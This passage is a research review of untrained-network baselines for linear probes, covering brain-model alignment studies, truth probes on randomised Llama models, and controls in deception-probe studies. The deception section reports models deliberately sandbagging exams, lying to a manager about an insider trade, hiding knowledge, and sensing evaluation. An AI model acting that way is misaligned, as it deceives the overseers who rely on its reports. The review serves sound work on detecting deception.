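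The modified AlexNet also begins with a fixed filter that removes colour and emphasises edges, so even its random version is partly designed. Truzzi and Cusack doubt that this explains the result, because an edge detector in earlier work matched IT much less well than AlexNet did. Their follow-up study (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) supported their hypothesis that the random network captures perceptual aspects of IT's activity, while the trained AlexNet captures semantic ones. Networks can therefore get similar scores by capturing different information, and the same may be true for sentiment in BERT.

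*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found a clear benefit from training in the same area. Trained image networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation in human IT than untrained ones, and fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by 124%. Fitting a readout can thus matter more than training the network, which is a reason to be careful with untrained networks that have very many features.

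Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner published a study of untrained networks in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide random networks with recordings from monkeys and humans, and some convolutional ones matched the recordings nearly as well as classic pretrained models. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. The successful designs reduced the number of image positions from layer to layer and greatly increased the number of filters. They matched the monkey recordings better than they matched recordings from high-level areas of the human brain.

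The result depended on the network's design, which makes it better evidence than a single high score that architecture explains the match between networks and brains. If any set of random features could do well, the type of architecture should matter little. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, likewise conclude that structure alone can help explain the match.

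*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* searches for convolutional architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the best ones matched it better than pretrained classifiers did under both regression and similarity analysis. Because the search used brain data to choose these architectures, their scores are not a baseline for what an ordinary architecture provides.

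### An advantage that depended on normalisation

Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, reported in April 2026 that an untrained network matched brain activity more closely than a trained one in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. The study, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used similarity analysis on fMRI recordings of three people who saw 720 images from the THINGS dataset. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022, but brightness alone, a single number per image, scored 0.054 on the same recordings.

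Leutenegger has since withdrawn the conclusion. The revised paper opens with a note that the result is not robust, and Leutenegger (2026) explains where the result came from in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*.

Every voxel has its own typical level of activity, so the patterns for all images share a common profile unless the researcher removes it. Suppose each image's pattern consists of a × (the shared profile) plus a part specific to that image, where both have length 1 and all the specific parts are perpendicular to the profile and to each other. For two images with strengths a₁ and a₂, the correlation between the patterns is

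a₁a₂ / √((a₁² + 1)(a₂² + 1))

If both strengths are 3, the correlation is 0.9, and if both are 1, it is 0.5, even though the specific parts have nothing in common in either case. The table of differences then mainly reflects how strongly each image activates V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. Activations in the untrained network also have a common profile, and its table reflected overall strength much more than the trained network's did. The untrained network's table therefore matched the brain's better, although its estimate of each image's strength was no more accurate.

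Leutenegger tested this explanation on a second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which covers eight people. The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained network's, both computed with the original form of similarity analysis.

| Normalisation of each voxel | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all of a person's trials | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

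The original study had normalised over all trials, but its 720 images all came from a single session out of twelve. That session's average pattern differed from the overall average, so a common profile remained. The NSD images came from 30 sessions, so the same normalisation left little of a common profile. With no normalisation, the untrained network was ahead in all eight people, as Leutenegger had predicted before downloading the unnormalised data. When he removed the effect of overall strength from both tables, the advantage of 0.116 became a deficit of 0.009.

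The untrained network never had the advantage under ridge regression, which fits a constant for each voxel and so absorbs any profile that all images share. The trained network was ahead in V1 at every level of spatial detail in both datasets, and in all eight NSD participants.

Leutenegger also fitted a regression to two simple maps of each image, one of brightness and one of local contrast. On a four-by-four grid, the maps take 32 numbers per image, compared with 512 for the network. They still did better than even the trained network in V1 in NSD, with a median correlation of 0.417, against 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. They also beat every network he tested with regression in THINGS. In an area that responds to objects, however, the maps did worse than both networks in NSD.

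The trained network's lead in object areas has also held up better than the claim about V1. In Leutenegger's *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), the trained network led in one of these areas at every image resolution, by 0.011 to 0.012 at the lowest and highest resolutions. In the later NSD analysis, it led in a similar area in all eight participants. These differences are small, but they occur where one would expect learning about objects to have an effect.

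The reanalysis has limits. THINGS has only three participants, one of whom had regression scores near zero. Leutenegger counts 24 of the 88 predictions he wrote down in advance as unmet, and the main regression analysis was not blind, because he had already seen part of the results. One advantage for the untrained network in THINGS, under a different measure of distance, remains unexplained. The reanalysis also doesn't refute the work of Kazemian and colleagues, because Leutenegger's main network has only 32 filters in the layer he compared with V1 and so provides little evidence about very wide networks.

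### What carries over to probes for honesty

Brain scores and probe scores both come from a linear readout of frozen activations, so several lessons from the brain studies apply directly to probes. Either readout can pick up word identity, length and position from an untrained network. A careless split between training and test data can also distort either score, though the direction may differ. Shuffling sentences before splitting them inflates brain scores, while putting the true and false statements about a city on opposite sides of the split tends to lower a truth probe's score.

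The effect Leutenegger found in V1 matters less for most probes. The constant b absorbs a component that all texts share, and a difference in means cancels it. Such a component could still distort a method that compares activations by cosine similarity without first subtracting the average.

The analogy with honesty probes is weaker here because brain recordings are noisy, and nobody knows exactly how high a perfect model would score on them. If a trained and an untrained network both reach an R² of 0.03, noise may be hiding a real difference. Honesty labels also contain errors, but a probe can often score close to 1.0 on them.

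Researchers don't choose what a voxel responds to, so Feghhi and colleagues had to guess that sentence length and position mattered and then test the guess. In an honesty dataset, the researcher writes or selects the examples and can match the two classes on length and even on wording, as in the balanced statements about cities and countries. But the researcher also sets the labels, which may not correspond to lying at all, whereas a brain recording is at least a measurement of the brain.

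The method that Feghhi and colleagues used for sentence length would also work for probes. A researcher could fit a classifier to the length and word counts of each transcript, then add the activations of an untrained network. If the activations don't improve the classifier, the simple features are enough to explain the untrained baseline. If they do, the activations contain information that length and word counts miss.

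## Truth probes on randomised language models

The algebra of untrained networks predicts that a linear probe on a random network will do little better than guessing whether a factual statement is true, if every word is equally common in true and false statements. Two experiments have tested truth probes on randomised Llama models, and both agree with this prediction.

### Llama-3.1-8B with random weights

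Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a truth probe finds a direction that the model already contains or builds one from the training labels. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and ran it on statements that assign animals to classes, such as mammals or birds. They trained four kinds of probe on the last token's layer-12 activations for 70% of the statements and tested them on the other 30%. The table shows AUROC.

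| Probe | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine (a linear probe that seeks the widest gap between the classes) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Difference in means | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The AUROC of 0.58 is probably noise. On a test set of 100 statements, half of them true, the AUROC of a probe that only guesses has a standard error of about 0.06.

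Bao and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces the truth direction, and for these statements the evidence is strong. They report only one random network, so the Monte Carlo test can't give a p-value below 0.5, but a gap of at least 0.42 is probably much larger than the differences between random copies. They also chose layer 12 because it best separated true from false statements in the trained model, which gives that model a small advantage.

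The larger limitation is that the test covered only one topic and one layer. Bao and colleagues also don't report a version that keeps the trained token embeddings, so their result doesn't show whether the structure comes from the layers or the embeddings.

### LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights

In January 2024, Samuel Marks, who had built the city statements with Max Tegmark, ran a related test on LLaMA-2-13B. He combined 1,500 city statements with their negations, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same name. He then used probes on the layer 14 activation of the final full stop to predict the name, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true.

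Marks shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and trained the probes again. The probes could still decode the name and the word "not" from the full stop, but they could not decode whether the statement was true. The first result is unsurprising, since random attention still carries some information about earlier words to the last token.

It is less clear how much the shuffling destroyed. Marks permuted each matrix "along the last dimension", which could mean two things for the token embeddings. If the shuffle rearranged the entries of every token's vector in the same way, "Paris" would remain exactly as close to "France" as in the trained model, and the experiment would resemble one that keeps trained embeddings. If it rearranged each token's vector differently, those similarities would disappear.

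### The exclusive-or of two arbitrary features

Marks ran the experiment mainly to test a suggestion by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that language models often represent the exclusive-or of features that they represent separately. The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". Marks found Shah's suggestion hard to believe and tried to refute it with a combination of features that a model has no obvious reason to compute.

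| Begins with "Alice" | Contains "not" | Exclusive-or | Rule: "yes" if either is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

On the trained model, a linear probe decoded the exclusive-or with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, and Marks concluded that Shah was right. It still worked when he subtracted the average activation from the negated and non-negated statements separately, so that a linear probe could no longer detect "not" by itself. It also worked when the name came at the end, and when the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

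On the shuffled model, the probe scored no higher than 75%. A linear probe can reach that score whenever it can decode both features separately, because the rule in the last column is right in three of the four cases. Adding one contribution for the name and one for "not" can't get all four right, for the same reason that no set of word weights can correctly classify the four statements about Paris and Tokyo. Training had therefore made a seemingly pointless label decodable, so a score well above the untrained baseline doesn't necessarily indicate a concept that the model uses.

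The shuffled model also helped Marks rule out the explanation that many layers of nonlinear operations produce such combinations by chance. He favoured the explanation that a trained model computes many features that correlate weakly with combinations such as "Alice and not", and that a probe can add up these weak signals. Another suggestion was that some attention heads carry information about both features, so that the presence of one slightly changes how the head passes on the other, and a probe could detect the change. The exclusive-or was a minor part of the activations. Negation and the name lay along the first and third main directions of variation, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

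The exclusive-or of two features cannot always be decoded well, whether the network is random or trained. Fabien Roger passed artificial inputs through ten random layers and found that the exclusive-or became decodable if the input contained many copies of each feature, but not if it contained only one. Another researcher tested a non-public trained model, using the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes exceeded 90% on each feature but reached only 75% on their exclusive-or.

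### Accuracies below chance

Some of the accuracies on the shuffled network were well below 50%. This worried several readers, since a probe that finds nothing useful should be right about half the time.

The small dataset is a likely explanation. Any accidental association between a word and truth in the training set is reversed in the test set, as with the true and false statements about Baghdad. The probe had fewer training statements than activation entries, so it could fit many of these associations.

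Accuracy can also fall below chance without a neural network. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and short character sequences in each statement. Their accuracy was 0.46 on the city statements and 0.45 on the negated ones, although the confidence intervals extend to 0.50 or above. A classifier trained on the city statements and tested on their negations scored only 0.35, because it had memorised some city-country pairs and adding "not" reverses the label of every pair.

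Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs, about twice the number of entries in each activation vector, to check that accuracies far below 50% did not occur with more data. Each input consisted of random text, either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely, and then the two extra words. The rerun supports the explanation based on small splits, but it didn't retest truth, because its labels marked whether the text continued in a likely way.

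In the rerun, the network did surprisingly badly at distinguishing "true" from "false", even though that word came immediately before the last token, which the probe read. Marks thought this was reasonable in hindsight. It also fits Chowdhury's formula for untrained attention, which favours the first tokens and gives the second-to-last token no special advantage. The bias towards the first tokens may have made "Alice" easier to detect at the start of a short statement.

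### How the datasets balance their words

Both truth results depend on how the researchers built their statements. In the city data, neither the city nor the country alone reveals the label, so a probe has to detect whether the two match. The label of an animal statement likewise depends on whether the animal belongs to the stated class.

Marks's combined dataset is harder still. "Oslo is in Venezuela" is false and "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true, so matching cities to countries is not enough to predict the label. The label is in effect the exclusive-or of whether the city is in the named country, which requires knowledge of geography, and whether the sentence contains "not".

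Other truth datasets don't have this protection. The table gives the accuracy that Garg obtained from wording alone, where guessing gives about 0.50.

| Statements | Accuracy from wording |
|---|---|
| City is in country | 0.46 |
| City is not in country | 0.45 |
| Assorted facts from the CounterFact dataset | 0.53 |
| Common claims | 0.62 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.65 |
| One number is smaller than another | 0.97 |
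| One number is larger than another | 0.99 |

The number statements are easy because their truth follows from a sum. "Eighty is larger than sixty" is true exactly when the first number minus the second is positive, so classifying it requires no information about specific pairs of numbers. An untrained network would probably score well above chance on these statements, although perhaps below 0.99, because its activations record word order less cleanly than Garg's features do. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Marks tested these statements on random weights. Their near-chance results therefore apply to balanced statements and don't show that truth probes in general have a low untrained baseline.

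Testing a probe on a different kind of statement removes much of this help from wording. When Garg trained on the number statements and tested on translations, a classifier using only wording scored 0.49, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.97 on both LLaMA-2-13B and the 70-billion-parameter version. This is good evidence that the trained models contribute something beyond wording. But transfer to a similar dataset can also give misleadingly low scores. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same numbers now have the opposite label. The probe on LLaMA-2-13B had an accuracy of only 0.07.

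### A harmfulness probe that works before training

A probe can score very high on an untrained language model when the words give away the label. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness probes across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers released its training history. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint, they computed the difference in means at layer 15.

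AUROC was about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including those near random initialisation, and stayed high throughout training. Maruyama and Pace attribute this to a small number of telltale words. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. In a test that paired harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same structure, they fell further, to between 0.5 and 0.7 at the random checkpoint. Paraphrasing only the harmless versions raised the early scores again, apparently because the two classes then differed in phrasing.

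These results come from an exploratory study, but they contrast usefully with the animal statements. Both experiments used a simple probe at a middle layer of a language model with billions of parameters. On untrained models, the probe scored near 0.5 when the label depended on matching two words and near 0.9 when the classes used different words. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than anything specific to truth or harmfulness.

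### How truth can become linearly decodable

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how training can make it possible for a linear probe to read whether two words match. Each of their training sequences contains two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". The attributes are either both correct or both random, so a model that can detect whether the first is correct can use this to set its confidence when predicting the second.

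This knowledge reduces the prediction error on the second attribute by the entropy of the true-or-false label. The reduction is one bit if half of the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. In their experiments, the separation between true and false sequences also appeared later when false ones were rarer. They cite a collection of news articles as evidence that there is a similar incentive in real text. In that collection, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. However, the labels mark events that did not happen according to the article, which is not quite the same as marking false statements.

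The simplest version of the model has one attention layer that averages over tokens. After training, the layer does the following:

- For "France", it adds the expected attribute, "Paris", and subtracts "France".
- For "Paris", it adds the matching subject, "France", and subtracts "Paris".

These contributions cancel in a true pair, but in the false pair "France, Tokyo" they leave "Paris" and "Japan" with a plus sign and "France" and "Tokyo" with a minus sign. These leftovers differ from pair to pair, so still no single direction represents "false". Ravfogel and colleagues use the same kind of sum over four statements as in the Paris and Tokyo example to prove that no linear probe can separate the classes at this stage.

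Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard length, makes separation possible. Suppose that every vector has two perpendicular parts of length 1, one for the current token and one for its position. In a true pair nothing else remains, so the total length is √2. In a false pair the leftover terms add a third perpendicular part, also taken to have length 1, so the total is √3. After division by the total length, the position part has length 1/√2 (about 0.71) in true pairs and 1/√3 (about 0.58) in false ones. A linear probe can use this difference to separate the classes, whichever cities and countries the pairs contain.

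A small transformer with trainable embeddings and attention behaved similarly. With 512 subjects and 512 attributes, it memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500. Neither a probe on the token embeddings nor one on the layer's output before normalisation did better than always choosing the more common class.

This mechanism makes the missing test, of a network with trained embeddings and random layers, more important. In the small transformer, each subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its attribute's embedding along the main direction of variation, so averaging alone cancelled much of that component for a true pair. Untrained attention also averages tokens, so a network with trained embeddings and random layers might retain some of the truth signal in the lengths of its vectors, and normalisation could make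 that signal available to a probe. In a larger model, where "Paris" and "France" may have similar embeddings, a matching pair would give a longer average instead of a shorter one, but the length would still be informative. Bao and colleagues' fully random network could not reveal this effect because its embeddings were also random.

### Truth probes on training checkpoints

Ravfogel and colleagues also followed a real model, Pythia-6.9B, from its random starting weights to the end of training. They gave it sequences of four factual statements from CounterFact, trained a probe to tell whether the context was true or false, and measured how often the model correctly completed a fact.

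| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Step 0 is another untrained baseline for truth, and it also shows no sign of a usable truth direction. Its score of 0.383 is below chance (0.5), possibly because of the same reversal between training and test data that affected Marks's probes. The final score of 0.831 is 0.331 above chance. Subtracting the step 0 score instead gives 0.448, but 0.117 of that comes from the baseline being worse than guessing.

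In Pythia, the separation between true and false statements grew alongside factual knowledge, without the long delay seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no evidence that layer normalisation itself creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers, so Pythia's mechanism may differ from the small model's.

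Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, trained probes on 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often attract false answers, probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. TruthfulQA's wording isn't balanced like that of the city statements, so it may account for some of the early accuracy. Still, adding a direction from halfway through pretraining to the finished chat model's activations raised its share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, slightly more than a direction from the chat model itself did.

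Post-training seems to change the truth direction little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very similar probe accuracies in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, even when a probe was trained on one version's activations and tested on the other's.

Pretraining may produce a representation of something narrower than truth, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on simple geographic statements in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, and applied them to negated statements. The probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, which suggests that they detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored "not". Probes trained on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly, so the information was present in another form. More capable models seem to do better. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements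 and tested them on negated ones, the probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

More pretraining does not steadily improve how well a model separates true claims from false ones either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training went on, their answers switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what merely sounds true. A probe trained only on obvious statements could likewise be detecting either truth or plausibility at any checkpoint, because the two coincide in those statements.

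## Controls reported in studies of deception probes

Truth probes score near chance on Llama models with random weights, but searches up to December 2026 found no study that ran a deception probe on such a network. Researchers report other controls, such as running the probe on harmless text, replacing its direction with a random one, or having a language model judge the transcript. These controls don't measure how much of a probe's score depends on what the network learned.

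### The Apollo Research probe

Several later studies build on Apollo Research's probe for Llama-3.3-70B, described in the conference paper *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the probe on pairs of examples in which the same true fact follows an instruction to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. They tested it on four datasets of Llama's own responses.

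| Test set | What Llama does | Honest / deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Plays a character with a reason to lie | 84 / 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | Reports an illegal trade to its manager | 669 / 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | Answers the manager's direct question about the trade | 24 / 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately gets certain exam questions wrong | 511 / 420 | 0.983 |

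Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama's answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as a control. At a threshold that only 1% of these answers exceed, their deception probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. However, the two groups differ in subject as well as in honesty, and many honest responses in the test scenarios also exceeded the threshold. The researchers think the probe responds partly to whether a scenario is related to deception.

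This measure is also sensitive to how the probe is built. Reading the activations two layers later cut the share of deceptive responses caught to almost zero on both insider trading sets, although the probe still separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt the probe on the same model and got almost the same AUROC on the role-play data as the conference paper, 0.963, but caught 87% of the deceptive responses at the 1% threshold, compared with 96% in the conference paper.

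As a black-box comparison, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had GPT-4o read each complete transcript and rate how deceptive it was on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, though it may have been helped by having produced most of the correct labels itself, using more detailed instructions for each dataset. Its score tells us little about how well an untrained network would do, because GPT-4o can notice that a trader's report contradicts an earlier message, while a linear probe on random weights mostly adds up the contributions of individual words.

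The probe could also separate honest from deceptive responses on identical boilerplate text, which shows that it uses more than the words at that position. Bajwa and Poesio make a similar point about their pairs, which differ only in the system prompt, so any difference in a reply token's score must come from context. But attention with random weights also carries context forward, so neither observation shows that the difference depends on training.

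### Later studies

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. With the standard instructions, the probe's average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. By contrast, when they trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

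Natarajan and colleagues argue that the instructions matter so much because instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive. However, the texts in each pair differ only in the instruction word, so the instructions would also determine the probe's direction in an untrained network. They didn't test whether the better instructions still help in such a network.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested seven types of probe on Mistral Small 3.1, using four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. One type reads the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar data, averaging 0.41 when trained on other data and 0.93 when trained on half of the dataset it was tested on. Both versions read the same token of the same trained model, so the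 difference comes from the training examples.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, built a probe without labelled lies. They had models play honest and deceptive characters and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the probe. The best version averaged 0.899 over five Liars' Bench datasets on Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.441 on Qwen2.5-72B. They also trained ordinary probes on Llama, each on a single dataset. These averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others.

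Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six Qwen and DeepSeek models argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions. Their best probes exceeded 90% accuracy. As one check, they repeatedly removed the direction a probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. In some models, nearly 100 directions predicted the label. This is weak evidence that the models learned to represent deception, because a random network also has a separate direction for each word that correlates with the label.

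Two other results from Boxo and colleagues are more relevant. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers of all the models, and it stayed near chance in the later layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. If the wording alone revealed the label, probes on these small models should have detected it too. This argument isn't conclusive, because the small models were also worse at following the instruction to deceive. The early layers are a weaker test, because little information about the text may have reached the final token by then.

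In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 0.965 at every layer. It was trained on honest and false answers about 12 facts in one subject, and it scored 1.0 on two other subjects. But every lie followed a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect this template. A separate experiment padded the honest prompts to equal length, but it tested a different measure, and padding doesn't remove the template.

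In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The table compares these studies with Bao and colleagues' test of a truth probe on random weights.

| Study | Model | Training data | Headline score | Controls | Untrained baseline |
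|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction pairs | AUROC 0.964–0.999 on four new datasets | Ordinary responses; GPT-4o reading the transcript | None found |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Instruction pairs, or the test dataset itself | 0.689 on average with pairs; at least 0.993 within nine of ten datasets | Standard instructions; instruction pairs about non-deceptive behaviour | None found |
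| *Beyond Liars' Bench* | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Other lies, or the test dataset itself | 0.13–0.84 for logistic regression on new datasets; 0.75–1.00 within a dataset | Other probe types; two depths | None found |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B and three others | Role-played characters | 0.899 on average on Llama | Random directions; random characters; identical replies; model before fine-tuning | None found |
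| Boxo and colleagues | Six models, 1.5B–14B | Arguments for right and wrong answers | Over 90% accuracy | GPT-4o judges; repeated removal of directions | None found |
| Nyoma | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Role-played lies and direct answers | 1.0 on new subjects | New subjects | None found |
| Zolfaghari | Five models, 1.4B–9B | Two fine-tuned copies of each model | At least 0.9997 | Shuffled labels; length; model before fine-tuning; unrelated fine-tuning | None found |
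| Bao and colleagues (truth) | Llama-3.1-8B | Statements about animals | 1.00 | Random weights | 0.50–0.58 |

### Why random directions are a weak control

A researcher can keep the trained network and replace the probe's weights with random numbers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study of whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built a difference-in-means probe from 16 pairs of prompts, which mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator, and tested it on 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 requests from real users. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness rather than a generic property of the activations.

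Random directions score 0.5 on average for any network and any labels. A random direction u is as likely as its opposite, −u, which reverses the ranking, so if u scores 0.8, −u scores 0.2. The activations affect only how widely the scores spread around 0.5.

That spread is often small because a random direction captures very little of the difference between the classes. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' average activations. Suppose that activations within each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A probe along δ then scores

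AUROC = Φ(‖δ‖ / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A random direction typically captures only about 1/√d of δ. If ‖δ‖ is 4σ and d is 4,096, the probe along δ scores 0.998, while a random direction typically scores about 0.52 or 0.48.

Random directions average 0.5 whether or not the network has been trained. The harmfulness probe on Olmo 3, for example, scored about 0.9 near random initialisation because harmful and harmless prompts used different words, but random directions on the same activations would still have averaged 0.5. A researcher who used random directions as the only control could have credited the model with learning a difference that was already in the text.

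A probe fitted to a random network is a much stronger control because it can exploit the text just as the original probe can. This matters for the evaluation study because benchmark prompts and user requests differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that their probe is unlikely to rely on those differences because its 16 training pairs match in style and content. This argument is reasonable, and it could be tested by fitting probes to random networks with the same pairs.

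Comparing a probe with random directions can still reveal a weak result. In the same study, the researchers correlated the probe's scores with how openly a model wrote about being tested. In four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation at any layer was weaker than the strongest one for random directions.

Random directions can be a demanding control when one difference dominates the activations. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 of them on a dataset where Llama denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, and the middle 95% of the AUROCs extended up to 0.926. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. This difference in wording apparently affects the activations so strongly that many random directions separate lies from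 honest answers, though some score the honest answers higher.

Comparing only replies that read "I do not know the answer" removes differences in the replies' wording. In this comparison, the random range ended at 0.733. The three main directions from role-played characters fell within it, scoring between 0.712 and 0.721, while a direction built to detect whether Llama knows an answer scored above it, at 0.793. The text could still help separate lies from honest denials, because they answer different questions and a random network's activations for the reply contain traces of the question.

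*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random projection as another control. It multiplies a trained model's activations by a random matrix to compress them to 64 numbers, then fits a probe to those. As the paper notes, this tests how much information survives compression and is not a chance baseline. It also differs from an untrained network baseline because the 64 numbers still come from a trained model.

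### Controls that use a different trained network

Zolfaghari's experiment shows why changing the weights can reveal problems that other controls miss. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Probes separated the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" copies almost perfectly in all five models. This result looks sound if the only controls are shuffled labels, with which the probes scored between 0.495 and 0.500, and a classifier that used only response length, which scored between 0.487 and 0.522.

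Zolfaghari then fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to whether answers were honest. Probes distinguished those copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Differently fine-tuned copies are evidently easy to distinguish whatever they learned, so near-perfect separation is not by itself evidence about honesty. The honesty direction had little overlap with the direction that separated the random-data copies, which suggests that they are partly separate signals. But the honesty direction scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on differently worded questions.

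The same study also ran the probes on each model before fine-tuning, and they scored between 0.72 and 0.84. Scores after fine-tuning were 0.16 to 0.28 higher. This difference measures the effect of fine-tuning but not of learning as a whole, because the models had already been pretrained. Some of the score before fine-tuning may come from differences in wording between the correct and incorrect answers.

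Al Zami and colleagues used a similar control on a Llama model fine-tuned to hide that it knows the user's gender. Their knowledge direction scored 0.861 on that model's activations and 0.629 on the original Llama's activations for the same transcripts. Since the text was identical, the gap must depend on the weights. But the evidence that the direction detects hidden knowledge is weak, because random directions reached 0.824 on the fine-tuned model and the same test on Mistral gave 0.440.

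*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* gives its lie detectors only the reply text at first, then the model's word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but more layers added little and did not always help on new kinds of lies. This suggests that a trained model's activations add information beyond the reply text.

A text-only classifier that averages random word vectors is close to an untrained network baseline, but it doesn't capture the information about position, length and earlier parts of the conversation that random layers pass on.

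### How far surface features go

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how well a classifier can pick out correct answers without a language model. They took 790 questions from TruthfulQA, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and described each answer by six numbers:

- how many negation words it contains
- whether it begins with a negation
- how often it hedges
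- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

A logistic regression on these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9% without using the question. Both answers to a question were always in the same part of the data, so the classifier was never tested on one after training on the other. The negation features mattered most. Removing the count of negation words lowered the AUROC to 0.641, and removing both negation features lowered it to 0.592. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so the correct answer is often a denial.

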